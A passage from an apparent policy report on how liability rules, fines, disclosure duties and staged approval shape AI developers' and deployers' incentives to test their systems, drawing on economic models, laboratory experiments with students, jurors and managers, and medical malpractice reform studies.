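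If a repair removes the defect completely, a higher charge for known defects doesn't weaken the incentive to test, because the chain has no remaining harm to pay for. Few repairs to AI systems are that complete. Suppose the $500,000 repair removes only three-quarters of the harm, and the chatbot is worth $3 million to the chain, so it would launch the repaired version anyway. With ordinary damages under strict liability, testing costs $50,000 plus a one-in-five chance of paying $500,000 for the repair and $500,000 for the remaining harm. The expected total is $250,000, still well below the $400,000 expected cost of launching without testing.

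If the law triples damages for defects the firm knew about, the remaining harm costs the chain $1.5 million and the average cost of testing rises to $450,000. The chain now does better by not testing, and customers lose the benefit of the repair. Any multiple above 2.5 for known defects has the same effect in this example.

A legislature could avoid this by tripling damages for every defect that the firm knew about or that a reasonable test would have revealed. An untested chatbot would then cost the chain $1.2 million on average, so the chain would test it. The multiplier that makes up for victims who never sue doesn't reward ignorance either, if courts apply it as Polinsky and Shavell proposed, because it depends on the firm's chance of escaping liability and not on what the firm knew. Texas rewards testing by exempting violations that a company discovers through its own tests.

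| Rule (thousands of dollars) | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Does the chain test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, complete repair | 400 | 150 | Yes |
| Negligence, judged by what the chain knew | 0 | 150 | No |
| Negligence, including failure to test | 400 | 150 | Yes |
| Strict liability, partial repair | 400 | 250 | Yes |
| Partial repair, triple damages for known defects | 400 | 450 | No |
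| Partial repair, triple damages for known or discoverable defects | 1,200 | 450 | Yes |

### Duties to publish test results

A duty to disclose test results can also discourage firms from testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compared requiring firms to disclose what they know about their products' risks with letting them choose whether to disclose it. For a given level of knowledge, mandatory disclosure is better because customers can use the information. But firms gather more information if they may withhold bad results, so voluntary disclosure can leave society better off.

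Suppose many vendors sell hiring tools, half of them safe and half risky. Buyers would pay $1.2 million for a tool they knew to be safe, $800,000 for one they knew to be risky, and $1 million if they couldn't tell which it was. Under mandatory disclosure, a vendor that tests has an even chance of getting either price, for an average of $1 million. It could get the same amount without testing, so it won't spend anything on a test.

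Under voluntary disclosure, the vendor can advertise a good result and say nothing about a bad one. Buyers will suspect silent vendors, but they can't tell those that hid a bad result from those that never tested. If 40% of vendors test, a silent vendor's tool is worth $950,000 on average. A vendor that tests has an even chance of getting $1.2 million or $950,000, which is on average $125,000 more than a vendor that doesn't test gets. It will pay up to that amount for a test, although buyers of risky tools never see the results.

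The same conflict between learning and disclosure exists under negligence, but Polinsky and Shavell found that the two disclosure rules have the same effect under strict liability. A customer who will receive full compensation for any harm has no reason to care how risky the product is, so the price doesn't depend on the test result and the firm has nothing to gain by hiding it.

This applies less well to a hiring tool. The applicants it rejects aren't the vendor's customers, and the chain that buys the tool may care about accuracy mainly because of its own legal exposure. The example also leaves out repairs. A vendor that can fix the defects it finds has a reason to test even if it must publish everything. Mandatory disclosure is most likely to reduce testing where a firm expects to find problems it can't fix.

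### What AI companies gain by not knowing

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks liability will discourage the leading AI developers from investigating their own systems. Test records can help a company's defence, but they also help a victim's lawyers show that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. A jury may also dislike a memo that coolly weighs a risk. Market pressure also discourages testing, because bad results can damage a company's reputation even if nobody sues.

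Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods have the same incentives, but regulators can require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be worse in AI because no comparable regime exists. He notes that California and New York require the largest developers to adopt safety protocols, so the gap is now somewhat smaller. He also considers the consequences more serious in AI, because so much of the expertise on the most advanced models is inside the companies that build them, and few outsiders can look for defects if those companies don't.

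Strict liability would only partly solve this, because evidence of bad behaviour can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Test records can also discourage testing even if damages are the same for known and unknown defects, because they can help victims prove their claims. In the example of the chatbot with the partial repair, suppose victims without test records can prove that the chatbot caused their loss 60% of the time. The chain then expects to pay $240,000 if it doesn't test. Testing would cost $210,000 if the victims' chances stayed the same, so it would be worth doing. If the records let every victim prove the claim, testing costs $250,000 and the chain doesn't test.

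Ramakrishnan gives an example in which strict liability is worse than negligence. A developer can let customers use a model on its own servers, where it can log what they do, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it. If criminals use the model in a cyberattack, the victims will find it much harder to prove which model was used if its weights were published. This gives the developer a reason to publish the weights, the riskier choice, under either rule, but under negligence it must weigh that reason against the chance that a jury will consider publishing them careless.

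Early lawsuits suggest that test records have some value as a defence. In the cases Ramakrishnan found over dangerous behaviour by a model, every developer that replied argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A company that had deliberately avoided testing would struggle to argue that its precautions were reasonable. Developers may still run only the tests they expect to pass and avoid investigating the more worrying questions.

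He suggests several changes that would make ignorance more expensive. If a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong for a person to do, or violates a clear expectation of safety, courts could let the case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness, so the developer would need its own evidence. Legislatures could increase damages if a developer that loses a case had not taken reasonable steps to discover the harm or had not hired competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for the failure to hire such evaluators.

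These proposals resemble the last row of the table, where the surcharge covers what the firm should have found. Ramakrishnan still doubts that they would be enough, partly because some harms are too large for any company to pay for. A company that learns it has caused a ruinous harm may take more risks while the case is pending, hoping to earn enough to survive. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and should give independent parties the power to check that they do.

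He argues from incentives and from experience in other industries, and does not measure how much testing AI developers have avoided. His argument is also about developers. A deployer such as a retail chain has similar reasons to avoid an awkward bias audit, but outsiders can repeat that audit more easily than they can study an unreleased model.

### When the developer thinks the risk is low

Even a firm whose own records pose no legal risk to it may skip testing if it underestimates the chance of a defect. Suppose the chain faces strict liability and a complete repair is possible, but its managers believe the chance of a defect is 2% when it is really 20%. They expect to pay $40,000 if they launch without testing. Testing would cost $50,000, plus a 2% chance of needing the $500,000 repair, for an expected total of $60,000. They therefore skip the test, even though the chain would be liable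 for all the harm.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models this kind of disagreement. A developer has a new AI system that is useful to its buyers but may harm everyone else. In the first period, it can release the system to the whole population or to a limited number of users. A limited release may reveal how harmful the system is, and the developer then decides whether to release it fully or withdraw it. The developer bears little or none of the harm, so without regulation it releases too many systems, and too widely.

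If the developer and society agree about the risks, a charge equal to the harm, payable once the harm has happened, leads the developer to make the same calculation as a regulator who cares about everyone. If the developer is more optimistic than society, the charge is still the right size, but the developer multiplies it by too low a probability. A developer that is sure its system is harmless ignores the charge.

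The regulator could try to correct for optimism with a higher charge. Managers who put the chance of a defect at 2% would test if damages were a little over 1.5 times the harm. If they put it at 0.2%, damages would have to be almost 13 times the harm. But the regulator can't see what managers believe, and managers have no reason to tell the truth about it. In the model, an ideal tax set in advance would be lower for pessimists, so every developer would claim to be one. A single tax rate would have to be set for the average developer, so it would be too high or too low for most of the others.

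Guerreiro and colleagues find that staged approval does better. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator sets a maximum number of users for a trial. After seeing the results, it either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't have to know what any developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator. Each one therefore wants a trial at least as large as the maximum, and ends up running the trial that the regulator wants.

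The best size for a trial balances what it teaches against the harm to the people in it:

trial users = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

Here N is the population, κ is the number of users needed to guarantee an answer, and α, which is below one, describes how the chance of an answer grows with the size of the trial. Λ is the expected future benefit of having the answer divided by the expected net harm from exposing people now. With a population of 1 million, κ of 10,000, α of 0.5 and Λ of 0.01, the best trial has 2,500 users and a 50% chance of producing an answer. A developer that underestimates the harm might put Λ at 0.015 and choose 5,625 users. Its trial would be more likely to produce an answer than the regulator's, but would expose the public to more harm than the better chance of an answer justifies.

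Trials in this model expose real people to the system. The model leaves out red-teaming and other tests that a firm can do in private. It also assumes that the regulator's view of the risk is right, so if an overly fearful regulator holds back useful systems, the model can't treat that as a mistake. If a release can't be reversed, as is roughly the case once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, a public trial can't inform any later decision, and the regulator can only permit or forbid it.

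Penalties still have a role in staged approval. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax can produce the same outcome if it confiscates the revenue of any developer that departs from the approved number of users. This is in effect a large conduct-based penalty, and it works on optimists because they can agree with the regulator on how many users their system has even though they may disagree on how dangerous it is. Guerreiro and colleagues find that charges for harm work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make firms pay in full.

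Some developers stage their releases without being ordered to. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release. This is consistent with the economic model, in which a developer runs a trial voluntarily if it bears enough of the harm or fears enough of it. A regulator has to worry about the developers that are too optimistic about the harm to run one.

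### How much more deployers invest when accidents cost more

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a formula for how deployers respond to higher penalties. In its economic model, one provider supplies a large language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider's safety training benefits all the agencies, and each agency can then add its own. When a chatbot makes a mistake, the agency loses reputation or faces a regulator's penalty.

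Tsoy measures safety investment by the amount of data a firm collects for safety training, including data from red-teaming. If the total is k, the cost of accidents for each unit of output is b/k^β, so more data means fewer accidents but with diminishing returns. A deployer then minimises Ab/k^β + λk, the profit it loses to accidents plus the cost of the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level it aims for:

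k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

In this formula, b is the accident cost that more safety data could reduce, and it rises with the fine per accident. β is how quickly extra data reduces accidents. A is the profit a deployer loses when its cost per unit of output rises by one. This loss depends on market size and the strength of competition. λ is the cost of collecting and using one more piece of data.

If β is 1, the formula becomes the square root of bA/λ, so doubling the accident cost raises the target by about 41%. A deployer that had aimed for 10,000 pieces of safety data would aim for about 14,100, and accidents would fall by about 29%. To double the target, the regulator would have to quadruple the accident cost. Doubling the accident cost raises the target by only 26% if β is 2, and by 59% if β is 0.5. The effect was similar on the curve in the previous section, where doubling what the chain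 expected to pay from $2 million to $4 million would have raised its testing by half.

The agency counts the provider's training toward its target. If that training is worth 6,000 pieces of data and the agency wants 10,000, it adds 4,000 itself. When the accident cost doubles, the agency's target rises by 41%, to about 14,100. The provider in this situation doesn't change its investment, so the agency adds about 8,100, roughly twice as much as before. Anyone who judged the penalty by deployers' spending alone would therefore overestimate how much safer the chatbots became.

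Competition makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since each wants lower costs than its rivals. But an extra competitor also reduces each agency's sales, and with them the amount it aims to invest. The provider may invest too little, because it bargains with each agency separately and can't charge for the full benefit of a safer model. Tsoy suggests subsidising the provider as one solution.

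Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, with good audits and sufficiently large fines. If a regulator finds only one accident in ten, a fine adds a tenth as much to b. He considers only smaller errors that become less common with more training data, not catastrophic risks. His approximation requires accident costs to be modest compared with the whole business, so the 41% figure may not hold for a penalty that threatens a deployer's survival. The model also leaves out Ramakrishnan's worry that collecting safety data can create evidence against the firm.

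A minimum safety standard never reduces total safety in Tsoy's model. A standard below what deployers already aim for changes nothing, and a higher one makes them do more or stop using the AI model. By Tsoy's account, Laufer and co-authors (2025) studied one provider and a single company using its model, and found that weak regulation could leave the system less safe than no regulation. This can happen if one party cuts its effort by more than the rule adds to the other's. Tsoy attributes the difference to the 2025 paper's simpler cost curve and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining.

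Neither model has been fitted to data from real AI companies, so which one to use depends on whose assumptions seem closer to a given market. Tsoy's model suits a market where many similar firms buy the same chatbot. A hospital that commissions a system from one supplier is closer to the case Laufer and co-authors studied. In that case, a regulator has more reason to check what the supplier does after a rule for the hospital takes effect.

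### Whether the deployer or the developer should pay

In Tsoy's main model, the deployer pays for accidents. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) ask whether it should. They use "operator" to mean an expert, such as a doctor or an architect, who relies on an AI system's advice, and conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads operators to check the system. They circulated an earlier version of the model in November 2025.

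The operator can choose a safe course that earns nothing or a risky one that earns V. The risky course does harm H to someone else with probability q, and also costs the operator d in reputation. The AI system advises on whether the risky course is safe. Its advice is sometimes a hallucination, a confident answer with no sound basis, which is no better than a coin toss. The operator can spend k on checking the advice, which exposes a hallucination with probability m. When the operator is liable and the activity is too dangerous to attempt without advice, checking is worthwhile only if:

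m/k ≥ q(H + d) / (V × [q(H + d) − V])

The left-hand side measures how good the check is relative to its cost. In one of their numerical examples, V and d are 4, H is 20, q is 0.3, m is 0.8 and k is 0.2. The left-hand side is then 4 and the right-hand side about 0.56, so the condition for checking is easily met. A liable operator checks the advice if the system is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range it ignores the system, and above it the operator trusts the advice without checking. If the developer is liable instead, this operator never checks, because it risks only its reputation.

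In De Chiara and colleagues' model, holding operators liable removes the developer's reason to improve the system. Buyers can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, so the developer can't charge more for a better product and invests only to avoid damages. Operator liability is therefore better only when checking catches enough errors to justify its cost and the system is good enough to use but not good enough to trust without checking. As the technology improves, checking matters less and the case for developer liability gets stronger.

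If operators could observe the system's accuracy, they would pay more for an accurate one, and operator liability would give both sides the right incentives. Reliable published test results could help operators observe it. This favours disclosure, but must be weighed against the finding that firms learn less when they must reveal everything.

Better checking by operators can also make developers less careful. In the numerical example, a check catches 80% of hallucinations, so a liable developer gains only a fifth as much from each improvement in accuracy when its customers check. Deployers' and developers' tests can therefore replace each other, much as they do in Tsoy's model.

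A compromise is to make the developer liable if the operator checked the advice, and the operator liable if it did not. This gives operators a strong reason to check and keeps some pressure on developers. But if a court can verify that a check took place but not what it found, an operator with little reputation at stake may check the advice, discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway, knowing that the developer will pay. A law that rewards deployers for testing would need to require them to keep the results as well as proof that they tested.

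In this model, the operator checks one piece of advice at a time after buying the system, which is closer to human oversight than to pre-deployment testing. The condition still helps to distinguish cases. Air Canada could have caught its chatbot's error with little effort, and liability gives an airline a good reason to check. A retail chain can't tell from one applicant's score whether the hiring tool made a mistake. It would need scores for many applicants and some record of how the people it hired performed, and the vendor may hold much of that information.

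## Experiments with people, jurors and managers

The economic models assume that a firm compares the cost of testing with what it saves in penalties. This assumption is hard to check with real firms because outsiders can seldom see how much a firm spends on safety. In a laboratory, researchers can set the penalty, record what people spend on care and change one rule at a time. Most participants have been students playing for small sums, and most of the experiments did not involve AI.

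### Care under different liability rules

*An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents* (Kornhauser and Schotter, 1990) was the first laboratory comparison of strict liability and negligence. Participants chose among many levels of care, and higher levels cost more but made an accident less likely. In theory, both rules should produce the same care if the negligence standard is set at the efficient level. In the experiment they didn't, and negligence did better. An accident in this experiment hurt only the person who had to pay for it. The experiment also had no group without liability, so it could not measure how much care people would have taken anyway.

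Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, added real victims and a group without liability. The 192 students they recruited at the University of Jena first did sums to earn a place in the main experiment, and 180 went on to it. Each made decisions as a firm with 40 tokens, and learned only later whose decisions would count. Each round had a 5% chance of an accident that would make another student lose everything, and the firm could pay one token to cut that chance to 1%.

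A selfish student would never pay for the one-token precaution without liability, but would always pay for it under either liability rule. The students paid 50% of the time without liability, 66% under strict liability and 70% under negligence. Angelova and colleagues found no significant difference between the two liability rules. These rates imply an accident risk of about 3% a round without liability, 2.4% under strict liability and 2.2% under negligence. Liability made less difference than the theory predicts because many students took care without it, and many others skipped care that would have saved them money under it. The saving was small, since the precaution reduced expected damages by 1.2 to 2 tokens.

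In half the sessions the victim had 50 tokens, more than the firm could pay, and the students took about as much care as in the other half. But the students still had at least 35 tokens to lose, and under strict liability the precaution was worth buying for anyone with more than 25, so this result doesn't refute the theory that judgment-proof firms take too little care. The experiment did not cover the case of a start-up with too few assets to make testing worthwhile.

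In *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2020) tested whether it matters who receives the money an injurer pays. The 308 participants in Bonn were nearly all students, and half acted as potential injurers. An injurer who spent nothing on care was certain to cause an accident. Spending 45 points lowered the chance to 65%, and spending 240 points lowered it to 20%. An accident cost the victim 300 points. In one version of the game the injurer then paid nothing, in another the injurer paid the victim 270 points in damages, and in a third the injurer paid a 270-point fine that went to charity.

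On average, injurers spent 49 points on care when they owed nothing, 99 when they faced the fine and 125 when they faced damages. Someone who cared only about money would have spent nothing in the first case and 45 points in each of the other two. Participants rated how appropriate each payment was, giving damages 4.35 out of 5 and the fine 2.33. Baumann and colleagues suggest that people may take more care under a rule they consider legitimate.

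Other experiments have not found the same advantage for damages. According to Baumann and colleagues, Hoeppner and co-authors (2017) found no significant difference between payments that reached the injured party and payments that did not. Desmet and co-authors (2020) studied people who could lie to another player for profit. The fine seemed to deter lying better than compensation did in repeated play. The fine in the Bonn experiment was also harm-based, and none of these three experiments tested a conduct-based fine, such as one for skipping an audit.

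Liability may also make people care more about those they could harm. In *Laws and Norms*, Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet let participants choose actions that earned them money but could cost strangers money. Participants gave more weight to the strangers' losses when a liability rule applied, even when enforcement was too weak to deter a selfish person. The effect seemed greater under strict liability than under negligence.

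### Class actions, tort suits and shared blame

*Assuring Civil Damages Adequately Deter* (Eisenberg and Engel, 2014) compared damages rules in a public-good game. In this kind of game, each member of a group can keep their money or put some of it into a common fund that benefits everyone. Contributions usually shrink as the game goes on, because people who give nothing share the benefits. In this version, a random draw decided in each round whether one player could claim damages from another. Under the different rules, the maximum claim was the harm to one person, the harm to the group (as in a class action), or three times the harm.

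When players could claim only for harm to one person, contributions still declined, though more slowly. Contributions held steady with triple damages, and also with class-action damages if the chance of having to pay was high enough. In an earlier version, *Assuring Adequate Deterrence in Tort* (2012), Eisenberg and Engel reported that damages greater than the harm brought contributions close to the best possible level, but they worried that some of the punishment was unjust.

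This pattern resembles the economic case for multiplying damages when many victims never sue, but it has a different explanation. Eisenberg and Engel chose the amounts so that a player who cared only about money would contribute nothing under any rule. They concluded that larger sanctions worked through people's concern for fairness or for others. A company's finance department may not respond the same way. They also warned that their game was not fully analogous to a class action and could not reproduce real decisions about precautions.

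In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (Cardi, Penfield and Yoon, 2012), the threat of a civil suit made no significant difference to how willing more than 700 first-year law students said they would be to take various risks. The threat of criminal punishment made them much less willing, which shows that the survey could detect deterrence. Each student received one of four versions of the survey, which differed only in the legal rules that applied. But the students risked nothing by their answers and had to imagine the lawsuit, while the players in Jena and Bonn knew exactly when they would have to pay.

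Harm from an AI system often involves both a developer and a deployer, and sharing liability between them may weaken its effect. In experiments by Dillbary, Metcalf and a co-author, people deciding whether to do something harmful considered whether the harm would happen without them, which led them to commit wrongs that group liability was supposed to prevent. A deployer might similarly reason that a flawed model would hurt people whether or not the deployer ran its own tests, though these experiments studied individuals, not companies linked by a contract.

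### Larger fines or more inspections

An expected penalty of $4 could be a 20% chance of a $20 fine or an 80% chance of a $5 fine. A risk-neutral person would treat the two alike. A risk-averse person, who prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average, should find the rare large fine worse.

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen 2009, published in a journal in 2012) tested this with 139 students at the University of Queensland. Each student decided 30 times whether to pay to comply with a regulation or risk an inspection and a fine. One decision, drawn at random, counted towards the student's earnings. In a separate set of lottery choices, 83% of the students were risk-averse. The table gives the students' decisions when compliance cost A$5 and the expected fine was always A$4.

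| Chance of inspection | Fine | Share who complied |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 | 33% |
| 40% | $10 | 49% |
| 60% | $6.67 | 17% |
| 80% | $5 | 17% |

The larger fines generally worked better, although the $10 fine did better than the $20 one. In periods when compliance cost more than the expected fine, compliance fell by a little under one percentage point when the chance of inspection rose by one point and the fine was lowered to match. Friesen concludes that regulators should put more effort into raising fines than into catching more offenders, especially since a larger fine costs them little.

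The last row of the table shows a simpler problem with small fines. Nobody gains by paying $5 to avoid an 80% chance of a $5 fine, and even certain detection would only make the two options equal. Likewise, a deployer gains nothing by paying for an audit to avoid a fine that is no larger than the audit's price. New York City's daily penalties partly avoid this problem.

Compliance rose sharply once the expected fine exceeded the cost of complying. When complying still cost $5 and the expected fine was $6, 79% of students complied if they faced a 30% chance of a $20 fine, and 81% if they faced a 60% chance of a $10 fine. At average values, an extra dollar of expected fine raised compliance by 16 to 18 percentage points. The amount of the expected fine mattered more than how Friesen divided it between size and likelihood.

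Studies of crime have mostly found the opposite, that certainty deters more than severity. Friesen notes that these studies have to estimate offenders' chances of punishment from imperfect records, and that criminals may enjoy risk more than students do. In a price-fixing experiment she cites, Block and Gerety (1995) found that students responded more to larger fines and prisoners more to a higher chance of detection.

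A deployer also has to guess the chance of detection, which the students in Friesen's experiment knew exactly. If a deployer's managers believe nobody will ever inspect them, raising the maximum fine has no effect. Friesen's advice also doesn't help with a start-up that can't pay a larger fine.

### The fine that made parents later

In *A Fine is a Price* (1998, published in 2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. They recorded lateness for four weeks, then introduced a twelve-week fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. More parents came late after the fine began, and they continued to do so after it ended.

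Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known explanation is the one in their title, "A Fine Is a Price." Before the fine, parents who were late felt they were imposing on the teacher. Once there was a fine, they could see the extra time as a cheap service they had bought. If this applies to AI, a small penalty for skipping a bias audit could be worse than none, because a manager who used to see the audit as a duty might start comparing its cost with a $500 fine.

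The main objection is that the fine was very small. The experiment gives no reason to think that a large one would also have increased lateness. The data were also limited to a weekly average for each centre. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) used the same design but collected more detailed data.

By contrast, lateness fell in the first year after a French city began fining late parents at its municipal day-care centres. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and explained that lateness caused trouble for staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude children as a last resort. Any of these features might explain the difference, and the change was not a randomised experiment. But the case suggests that people need not treat a fine as the price of ignoring a duty if the authority explains the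 duty and can impose a stronger penalty.

The laboratory results also suggest that penalties do not usually backfire in this way. Students in Jena and Bonn took a good deal of care without any liability, so they had a sense of duty that a penalty could have displaced, but they took more care when researchers added one. The parents in Haifa also saw the teacher every day. A retail chain has no such relationship with the applicants its hiring tool rejects, and may have less sense of duty to lose.

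### Jurors and written risk analyses

A firm may avoid looking for defects if it expects a court to hold the results against it. Whether that fear is justified depends partly on jurors, who decide many American damages claims. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu suffered severe burns. In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi attributes the award partly to the company's analysis of the risk of fires and the cost of changing the design.

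Viscusi tested this reaction in 2000 on almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They read about car accidents in which the manufacturer had decided against a safety improvement, in some versions after weighing its cost against the risk. Even a sound analysis did not protect the company, and Viscusi concluded that it made punitive damages more likely. Awards were higher if the company had put a higher value on human life, perhaps because the large figure in its documents gave jurors a starting point. That penalises the wrong companies, because those that value life more highly will pay for more safety improvements.

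*Punitive Damages: How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency* (Viscusi, 2002) reports a later pair of experiments in which awards also varied with how the company's analysis was presented at trial. Viscusi also gave mock jurors model instructions meant to produce economically efficient awards, but they were unable or unwilling to follow them. Jurors would need to follow such instructions if courts adopted a formula like Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier.

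The psychologist Robert MacCoun was not surprised by the main finding. In his comment, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, he recalled the scandal that followed when it emerged that Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to the Pinto. People who remember the Pinto may see such an analysis as evidence of callousness. Viscusi thinks this reaction is a mistake, but that depends on whether punitive damages should only promote efficient precautions or should also express a community's anger.

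Other critics doubted that the experiments reveal much about real juries. Viscusi and four colleagues collected about twenty mock-juror experiments in a 2002 book, which argued that jurors award punitive damages too often and in erratic amounts. Neil Vidmar of Duke Law School accused the book of "avoidance, error and overreaching" in the subtitle of *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*. Participants in Viscusi's 2000 study answered a survey, so they heard no witnesses or opposing lawyers and did not deliberate. According to Feigenson's summary of the book's findings in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, awards became larger and more variable when jurors deliberated, so deliberation might not have helped the company. In real cases, judges can also reduce an award, as in the BMW case.

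For an AI deployer, the riskiest record is probably a memo that identifies a defect, prices the repair and recommends launching anyway. The manufacturers in Viscusi's scenarios had done the same. He did not ask jurors about a company that tested its product and fixed the defects it found, and such a company's records might well help it. But few deployers can fix every error a chatbot makes, so an honest test report will usually list some that remain. A deployer has good reason to record why it considered those errors tolerable and what it did to limit the harm, and to avoid putting a dollar value on the people affected.

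Jurors also decide whether a company that did not test was negligent. In four experiments, Jaeger (2021) found that people judged whether behaviour was reasonable by what others do, and never by whether a precaution was worth its cost. If most retailers launch chatbots without testing them, a jury may find the lack of testing acceptable even where a $139,000 test would prevent far more harm than it costs. Once testing becomes common, a retailer that skips it will look careless, even if its chatbot poses little risk. Negligence law may therefore do little to get retailers to start testing, but may help testing spread later.

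Jurors seem to have particular trouble with rare disasters. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reported that almost 500 jury-eligible people applied negligence rules badly, and made the largest errors when the chance of harm was small and the loss was large. State judges made fewer mistakes about risk. These findings add to the doubts about Weil's proposal to award punitive damages for near misses.

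### Managers who read about AI regulation

Only one experiment here involved both managers and AI, and it tested information about regulation, not actual penalties. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States. They randomly assigned managers to read different proposals for regulating AI, then asked them about ethical issues and their plans for AI.

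In *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* (Larsen and Lee, 2022), managers who read about regulation attached more importance to safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency. They also intended to spend more on developing an AI strategy, including its ethical side. But they planned to spend less on training employees to use AI and on buying AI software, and they were less inclined to adopt AI. Larsen and Lee describe this as a trade-off between attention to ethics and the spread of AI.

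The shift in spending is only somewhat encouraging, because an "AI strategy" could include a bias audit or could consist of a consultant's report and a list of principles. Training employees can also be a safety measure, for example if it teaches recruiters when to overrule a score, so moving money from training to strategy might make a deployment less safe. The lower interest in adoption fits the economic prediction that higher expected costs will stop some launches, possibly including useful ones.

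The survey also came before the boom in generative AI. Managers who considered AI optional in 2022 may now think they can't compete without it, in which case news of a regulation would deter fewer of them. The researchers varied the proposed regulation, not the size of a fine, so their results can't show how large a penalty would have to be to change a manager's plans.

### From participants to firms

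Students are a less obvious stand-in for companies than for consumers or drivers. Friesen defends using them by arguing that many will become the managers who make compliance decisions. But a company's decision about testing usually involves engineers, lawyers and executives, and an insurer may pay part of any damages. The students decided alone, without insurance, and paid immediately if they lost. They also played for small sums, earning about A$30 on average in Queensland, €14 in Bonn and under €9 in Jena.

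Friesen's finding that large fines deter more than frequent ones may also not apply to companies, because it depends on risk aversion, and economists disagree about whether companies are risk-averse. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on a firm's size and finances. A small firm that has trouble borrowing may behave much like a cautious student, while a large one can treat an occasional fine as an ordinary expense.

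Mock jurors are closer to the people they represent, because real jurors are also ordinary citizens. The doubts about those studies are about how a written scenario differs from a trial. The researchers who surveyed managers asked the right people but recorded only their intentions. Managers can say they will spend more on ethics without having to do it, and those who have just read about regulation may guess which answer the researchers hope for.

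The laboratory results are more useful for the direction of an effect than for its size. In both the Jena and the Bonn experiments, people took more care when they had to pay for accidents. But strict liability raised care by about a third in Jena, while damages raised it to two and a half times the no-liability level in Bonn. The students were similar, and the games differed mainly in the cost and effectiveness of care. These two factors also vary the most between AI systems, so neither figure can predict how much more testing a given penalty would produce.

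## What happened when damages rules changed in medicine, aviation and medical implants

In a natural experiment, a new law changes what one group of people can claim in court but not what another group can, and researchers compare how the two groups' accident rates change. Anything that affects both groups alike, such as a new drug or a recession, cancels out, so the remaining difference is an estimate of the law's effect.

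Many of these experiments come from American medicine, because states changed their malpractice laws at different times. Most reduced the damages that injured patients could collect. If the fear of paying damages makes doctors and hospitals more careful, injuries should have risen afterwards.

### Births after two kinds of reform

Many states have capped noneconomic damages, the part of a malpractice award that compensates for pain and suffering. Some states also changed joint and several liability, which let a patient injured by a doctor and a hospital nurse collect the whole award from either the doctor or the hospital, even if that defendant had caused only a small part of the harm. The typical reform let the patient collect the whole award only from a defendant that was at least half to blame.

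In *First Do No Harm?* (2006; journal version 2008), Currie and MacLeod separated the effects of the two reforms. They used a 10% sample of births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their laws, and controlled for the mother's characteristics, differences between counties and each state's trend. Caps on noneconomic damages increased caesarean sections by about 5% and preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by 6%. Joint liability reform reduced caesareans by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%. Neither reform affected complications that doctors can seldom prevent, such as a breech birth, or newborns' scores in a standard health check.

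Many people expected caps to reduce caesareans, because they thought doctors performed them to avoid lawsuits. But a caesarean earned a doctor roughly twice as much as a normal delivery, and Currie and MacLeod think that fear of liability had been restraining doctors in doubtful cases. They explain the second reform with a formula for what a doctor expects to pay, which in words is:

expected liability = λ × (cost of the doctor's own errors) + (1 − λ) × (cost of the hospital's errors)

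Here λ measures how closely the doctor's liability follows the doctor's own conduct. Suppose more care in the delivery room would prevent $1,000 of expected awards. A doctor with a λ of 0.6 gains $600 from taking that care, and a reform that raises λ to 0.9 increases the gain to $900. Nobody can measure λ directly, but the formula shows how a penalty can encourage more care without getting larger, if it depends more on the payer's own conduct.

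The timing of the changes supports the view that doctors were responding to the law. A new cap applied only to later treatment, so doctors had no reason to act before it took effect. But when a court struck down a cap, the ruling also covered treatment given while the cap was in force, so doctors who expected such a ruling had a reason to change early. Currie and MacLeod found fewer caesareans in the year before courts struck down caps on noneconomic damages.

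Their result for caps and complications is weaker. It became less precise when they left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. Later work has also cast doubt on the effect of caps on caesareans. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 findings on malpractice reform and listed five studies in which caps had no detectable effect on caesareans in the main sample or an important subgroup. The result for joint liability has held up better. They counted six findings that link joint liability reform to better obstetric care, three that show no effect and none that show harm.

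### Injuries in hospitals after caps

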